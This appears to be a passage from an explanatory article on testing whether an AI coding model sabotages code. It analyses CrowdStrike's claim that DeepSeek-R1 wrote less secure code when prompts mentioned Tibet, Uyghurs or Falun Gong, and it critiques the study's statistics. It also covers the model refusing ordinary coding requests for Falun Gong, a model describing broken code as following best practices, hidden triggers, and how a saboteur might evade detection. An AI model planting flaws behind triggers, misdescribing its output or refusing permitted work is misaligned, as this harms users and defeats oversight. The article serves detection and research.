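A high rate of accidental weaknesses makes sabotage harder to detect, because the measured rate varies more by chance and there are fewer secure answers that sabotage could make insecure.

A tester can therefore learn more from tasks the assistant nearly always gets right. Current models pass most of Veracode's SQL injection tasks and fail most of its log injection tasks, so a SQL injection flaw is much better evidence that the weakness is deliberate than a log injection flaw. A clever saboteur might avoid detection by choosing a weakness that models already leave in most of the time.

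### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim of this kind concerns DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

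CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 security categories, such as databases and cryptography. It varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The basic version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The other versions added a setting (such as "for a financial institution"), a political reference (such as "run by Uyghurs"), or both. None of the additions were relevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each task to the model five times under each of the 121 versions, which gave 30,250 answers per model, 250 for each version.

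The researchers ran the published model themselves, without the filters that DeepSeek may apply in its app. They also tested several other models, including a smaller one trained on R1's answers and two open models from Western companies. A language model judged the security of every answer.

With no trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs, Tibet and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The smaller model showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

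In one CrowdStrike example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure payment code from a plain prompt. When the prompt also mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote secret values into the code, read the user's data in an unsafe way and produced invalid PHP, yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In another example, CrowdStrike combined several triggers in a request for a web application for a Uyghur community. The application worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every application had severe flaws, and 35% hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

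The second example is a weak comparison because the two requests differed in more than the sensitive words, and because CrowdStrike chose triggers that its first study had already identified.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. It often planned a full solution in its reasoning and then declined in its final answer. CrowdStrike had no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

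### Whether the rise could be chance

A rate of 27.2% is 68 of 250 answers, and 19% is about 47 or 48. If the answers are independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). That would pass the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but there were 120 versions to compare with the plain prompt. About six of them should differ "significantly" even if none of the added phrases has any effect. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.0004, far below the p-value for the Tibet result.

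The difference might still be real. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison with 250 answers on each side would pass the strict threshold only about 9% of the time. The study was too small to test 120 versions one by one.

There are also reasons to think the unpaired calculation gives too high a p-value. Both groups answered the same 50 tasks, so differences between tasks cancel out in a paired comparison. If answers to the same task are similar enough (r above roughly 0.6 in the formula for effective sample size), the p-value could fall below 0.0004. CrowdStrike's baseline may also combine several versions, and treating its 19% as exact would reduce the p-value to about 0.001. CrowdStrike doesn't name its test, so it's unclear which of these applies.

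The results for the sensitive phrases also moved in the same direction, which is harder to explain by chance than one high figure. But CrowdStrike probably compared every version with the same baseline, which weakens this evidence. If that baseline was 2 or 3 points too low by chance, every version would look worse.

The published list contains 24 settings and 8 political references. The number 121 fits a design in which CrowdStrike tested 13 named organisations by themselves and combined the other 11 settings, plus "no setting", with each reference and with none (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). If so, CrowdStrike has about 3,000 answers that mention Tibet and 3,000 matching ones that mention no place. Comparing them could detect a rise of about 3 points and would be far more informative than the one Tibet version that CrowdStrike reported.

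Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad result. He points out that CrowdStrike's report gives no rate for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet outside industrial control systems.

Press reports from September 2025, based on the same research, support part of his suspicion. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which reproduces part of a Washington Post article, says industrial control systems were the riskiest type of request even without a political reference, with flaws in 22.8% of the answers. Adding Tibet therefore raised the rate by 4.4 points, to 27.2%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.26). The industrial setting accounted for almost half of the published 8.2-point rise.

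The highest rate in the press reports is 42.1%, for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State. This can't be a share of all 250 answers, because 42.1% of 250 isn't a whole number. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State, so the figure is probably a share of the roughly 97 answers that contained code. If so, the difference from 22.8% has a p-value of about 0.0003, just under the strict threshold. But Western models refuse to help the Islamic State at all, so reluctance to help it is hardly specific to Chinese politics.

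Refusals can also raise the vulnerable rate without making any code worse. In an invented set of 50 tasks, 30 are easy, with 5% of answers vulnerable, and 20 are hard, with 40% vulnerable, so the average is 19%. If the model refuses 60% of the easy requests and 22.5% of the hard ones, or 45% overall, then 24.7% of the remaining answers are vulnerable, although the rate for each kind of task hasn't changed. Comparing answers task by task would avoid this problem. CrowdStrike doesn't say how it counted refusals.

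### What the judge's errors allow

CrowdStrike's judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly selected answers with the same instructions. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy and an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision) of 0.89.

Together the two figures imply that the judge was right about roughly 32 vulnerable and 45 secure answers and wrong about 8. They don't show which way the 8 errors went, and the formula for correcting a rate for the judge's errors gives very different results for the two extremes:

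| If all 8 errors were | Sensitivity | Specificity | True baseline | True rate with Tibet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100% | 85% | 5% | 14% |
| Missed flaws | 80% | 100% | 24% | 34% |

So the true baseline could be from about 5% to 24%, and the small number of checked answers adds more uncertainty. The gap between the two prompts stays near 10 points either way, so the judge's errors can't explain the rise if they are equally common for both prompts.

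That may not hold. An answer to a prompt about Tibet may mention Tibet in a comment or in the application's name, and the judge, a language model, could react to the word. If it wrongly flagged an extra 5% of the secure answers that mentioned Tibet, that alone would add about 4 points. Removing all such mentions before the judge reads the code would prevent this, but CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it did. The 85 checked answers were probably also a poor match for DeepSeek-R1's baseline answers, since the judge must have flagged between 38% and 47% of them, at least twice the baseline rate.

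### An attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes four experiments that found no noticeable effect. The work was part of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

1. The closest copy of CrowdStrike's method used two of its triggers and a control prompt, with 20 tasks and five answers to each. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.
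2. A second version asked the judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection.
3. A test of general programming ability found that DeepSeek-R1 solved problems normally with the triggers present, even when the prompt was more openly hostile to the Chinese government.
4. The last experiment ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a published set of security tasks, and judged them with static analysis.

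Most of these experiments were too small to be evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per group, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would produce a statistically significant result only about 28% of the time. With 282 per group, it would do so about 64% of the time, assuming the same baseline.

In the first experiment, the judge rated about 85% of DeepSeek-R1's answers vulnerable even without a trigger. One reader suspected false alarms, but after looking through the answers concluded that the code really was that insecure. The increase CrowdStrike found is equivalent to making about one in ten secure answers vulnerable. At an 85% baseline, the same effect would raise the rate by only 1.5 points, and detecting it would take about 8,500 answers per group.

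The replication is still informative about the test, because the same model had a baseline of 19% in one study and 85% in the other, although both used a five-point scale and a model judge. gersonkroiz cautions that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the people who tried to repeat it had no background in security, so the failure may be theirs. But until CrowdStrike publishes its tasks, its answers and the rate for each version, others can't know exactly what to repeat.

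### Why a phrase might change the code

If the effect is real, it still needs an explanation, and several don't involve a saboteur.

Irrelevant text in a prompt can change a model's code for no political reason. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of AI-written Chrome extensions, found that more detailed descriptions increased the vulnerability rate of most models.

User details have a similar effect on whether code works. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two models that they were assisting developers of various nationalities, genders and levels of experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, compared with a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were correct less often, by 1.54 points on average, and those of the open model GPT-OSS-120B were correct more often. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern, but the tasks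 were programming puzzles, which offer few chances to write a vulnerability.

The Washington Post's sources suggested that uneven training data could be another explanation. Public code connected with Tibet or Xinjiang might come from less experienced programmers, while code for American projects might be cleaner. The most secure code in the tests was for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. But if uneven data is the cause, other companies' models, which learn from much of the same public code, should also write less secure code for Tibet. Security flaws should also be more common in code for places that are just as rare in public code but politically unimportant to Beijing, such as Bhutan.

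CrowdStrike speculates that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". DeepSeek may have trained its models to comply, and the models may then have learned to associate names such as Falun Gong with something negative. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code.

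There is good evidence for the first step. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 10 on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in both Chinese and English, and its reasoning repeated the Chinese government's position. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer model, also has political limits. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), it complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims, but only 18% when the claims were critical of China and grounded in fact.

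The step from political training to insecure code has much less support. CrowdStrike cites emergent misalignment, a finding by Betley and colleagues. They trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis. CrowdStrike's explanation needs the reverse, with insecure code as the result of the training, and the political training it starts from need not contain anything like insecure code.

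Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how a trigger can arise without anyone choosing it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, but had nothing to do with recipes, up to 8.7% of its answers to a given question were misaligned.

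Insecure code had the same effect. After training on a mix with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4%. Dubiński and colleagues also found the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. A developer could therefore unintentionally create a model that behaves badly only around certain topics. But in all of these experiments, researchers had put harmful examples into the training data, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek's data linked Tibet or Falun Gong with similar examples.

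Researchers could test CrowdStrike's guess by fine-tuning an open model to refuse questions about a few invented political topics or to answer them with official positions. The training examples would contain no code. The researchers could then measure whether the model writes less secure code when the prompt mentions those topics.

Deliberate sabotage remains possible, but the published results fit it poorly. The flaws affected about one in ten answers that would otherwise have been clean. A saboteur might choose a low rate to avoid detection, but the code in the payment example didn't run, which would alert the victim. It is also odd to plant flaws in code for Falun Gong while refusing 45% of its requests outright, since refusals draw attention.

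CrowdStrike reported that the model's refusals appeared only after its reasoning had ended, but did not report this pattern for the vulnerabilities. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, goes beyond this evidence. It states that the vulnerabilities appeared only after the reasoning had ended, and treats this as a sign of bias rather than bad training data.

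The explanations make different predictions, which a tester can check without access to the training data:

| Explanation | Same phrase, other companies' models | Other phrases, same model | Does the code still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No rise | No lasting rise | As often as before |
| Distraction by irrelevant text | Similar rise | Any odd phrase raises the rate | Probably less often |
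| Poor training code from the region | Similar rise | Rarely mentioned places raise it | Probably less often |
| Side effect of political training | Little or no rise | Other sensitive topics raise it | Probably less often |
| Planted flaws | No rise | Only the chosen phrases raise it | As often as before |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because a government that wanted sabotage would choose the same topics that political training covers. A politically sensitive trigger therefore fits both, and the main remaining clue is the state of the rest of the code. CrowdStrike didn't publish functional test results for its 50 tasks.

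### What would count as evidence of intent

Stronger evidence would start with a plan written before any code is generated. The plan names the triggers, the tasks, the judge and the statistical test, so the tester can't choose the most striking result afterwards. Naming fewer triggers also reduces the data needed. Detecting a rise in insecure answers from 19% to 27.2% takes about 410 answers per group for one trigger named in advance, about 670 for eight triggers, and about 1,000 for 120.

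Each prompt with the trigger needs a control prompt that is identical except for the trigger. *The Language of Security* (2026) builds its prompts in a similar way, by removing exactly one grammatical part from each original. The control should replace the trigger with a neutral phrase of the same length, because otherwise the test can't separate the meaning of the phrase from the effect of adding words. For example, "based in Tibet" could be paired with "based in Bhutan", and "run by the Falun Gong" with the same phrase naming a religious group that China doesn't ban.

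The tester can then analyze the results by shuffling them. Suppose the model gives five answers to a task without the trigger, one of them vulnerable, and five with it, three of them vulnerable. The tester shuffles all ten, deals them into two groups of five, does the same for every other task, and recalculates the overall difference between the groups. The tester repeats this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Because answers never move from one task to another, hard tasks can't distort the comparison.

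Differences between prompts can come from chance, as *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers gave seven models standard programming tasks and told them to take on the identity of a person of a certain gender, country or occupation. They then measured how similar each of the 30.7 million resulting programs was to a reference solution. Country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task set. But there were fewer programs for each country than for each gender or occupation, so the country averages varied more by chance. When the researchers compared the results with shuffled data, the typical spread between countries matched what chance would produce, with a ratio of 1.00. The differences between occupations were real but tiny. The study didn't measure security, but chance can also create misleading differences in a list of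 121 prompt versions with 250 answers each.

Comparison models show whether a reaction is specific to one developer. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to a target model and to models from other companies, then test whether the target's answers differ more than the others differ among themselves. They include DeepSeek-R1 twice, once from DeepSeek's own website and once as hosted by Amazon, which helps separate what is in the model from what a company adds around it. They say the method detects deviation from other models but can't determine whether it is intentional. For code, the test should compare how much the trigger changes each model's rate of insecure code. If mentioning Tibet raises DeepSeek's rate by 8 points and the Western models' rates by 6, only 2 points are specific to DeepSeek.

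McDanel proposes checking individual programs with other, independently trained models. Each model calculates how likely it would have been to write the program, fragment by fragment, and the program is suspicious if these likelihoods are very low. The method requires models with different origins. The malicious part also has to be large, because the score is an average over the whole program. A common weakness such as a database query built by joining strings would probably pass, because it is only a few fragments long and other models write it too.

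Other people then need to repeat the test with new tasks and a different judge. Exploit tests would be best, because the prompt's wording can't bias the result of an attack on the code. The types of flaw also matter. Ordinary carelessness is a much less likely explanation if code written with the trigger nearly always has the same weakness in the same kind of function, and otherwise works perfectly, than if it has a few more flaws of every kind.

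A test that finds no flaws covers only the triggers tested. If a tester tries one phrase on tasks that the model normally gets right and none of 300 answers is flawed, the rate of flawed answers with that phrase is probably below 1%. Another phrase could still trigger flawed code. McDanel's examples are a particular copyright notice or author's name, which no outsider would think to include.

Researchers can also examine the internals of open models. There has been some progress on this since 2025, when McDanel considered it infeasible to inspect a model's parameters directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a tool that learns which internal features two models share and which exist in only one. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek model built on it, they found a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.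 Strengthening or weakening this feature in Qwen changed whether the model censored its answers. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama, so a political feature is not by itself a sign of sabotage. The method is designed to miss little, so it produces more false positives, which is a weakness when testing for sabotage.

Nobody has published such an inspection for insecure code in DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times as large as these models. A convincing result would be a feature that activates when the prompt mentions Tibet and that, when switched off, returns the rate of vulnerable code to the baseline. This would locate the cause inside the model but wouldn't show whether somebody put it there on purpose.

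Only training records could come close to settling whether a weakness is deliberate. They might include training examples that pair the trigger with flawed code, a reward that favours such code, or instructions to the people who wrote the examples. Records without such evidence would also be informative, for instance if the political training data contained no code. DeepSeek had not responded to the Washington Post's questions when the first results appeared. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so some documentation probably exists, but outsiders can't see it.

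Even proof that somebody planted a flaw wouldn't show that the developer did it. An attacker could have tampered with public code that ended up in the training data, or published an altered copy of an open model under a similar name. A tester can quickly rule out an altered copy by comparing the digital fingerprints of the model files with those of the developer's release.
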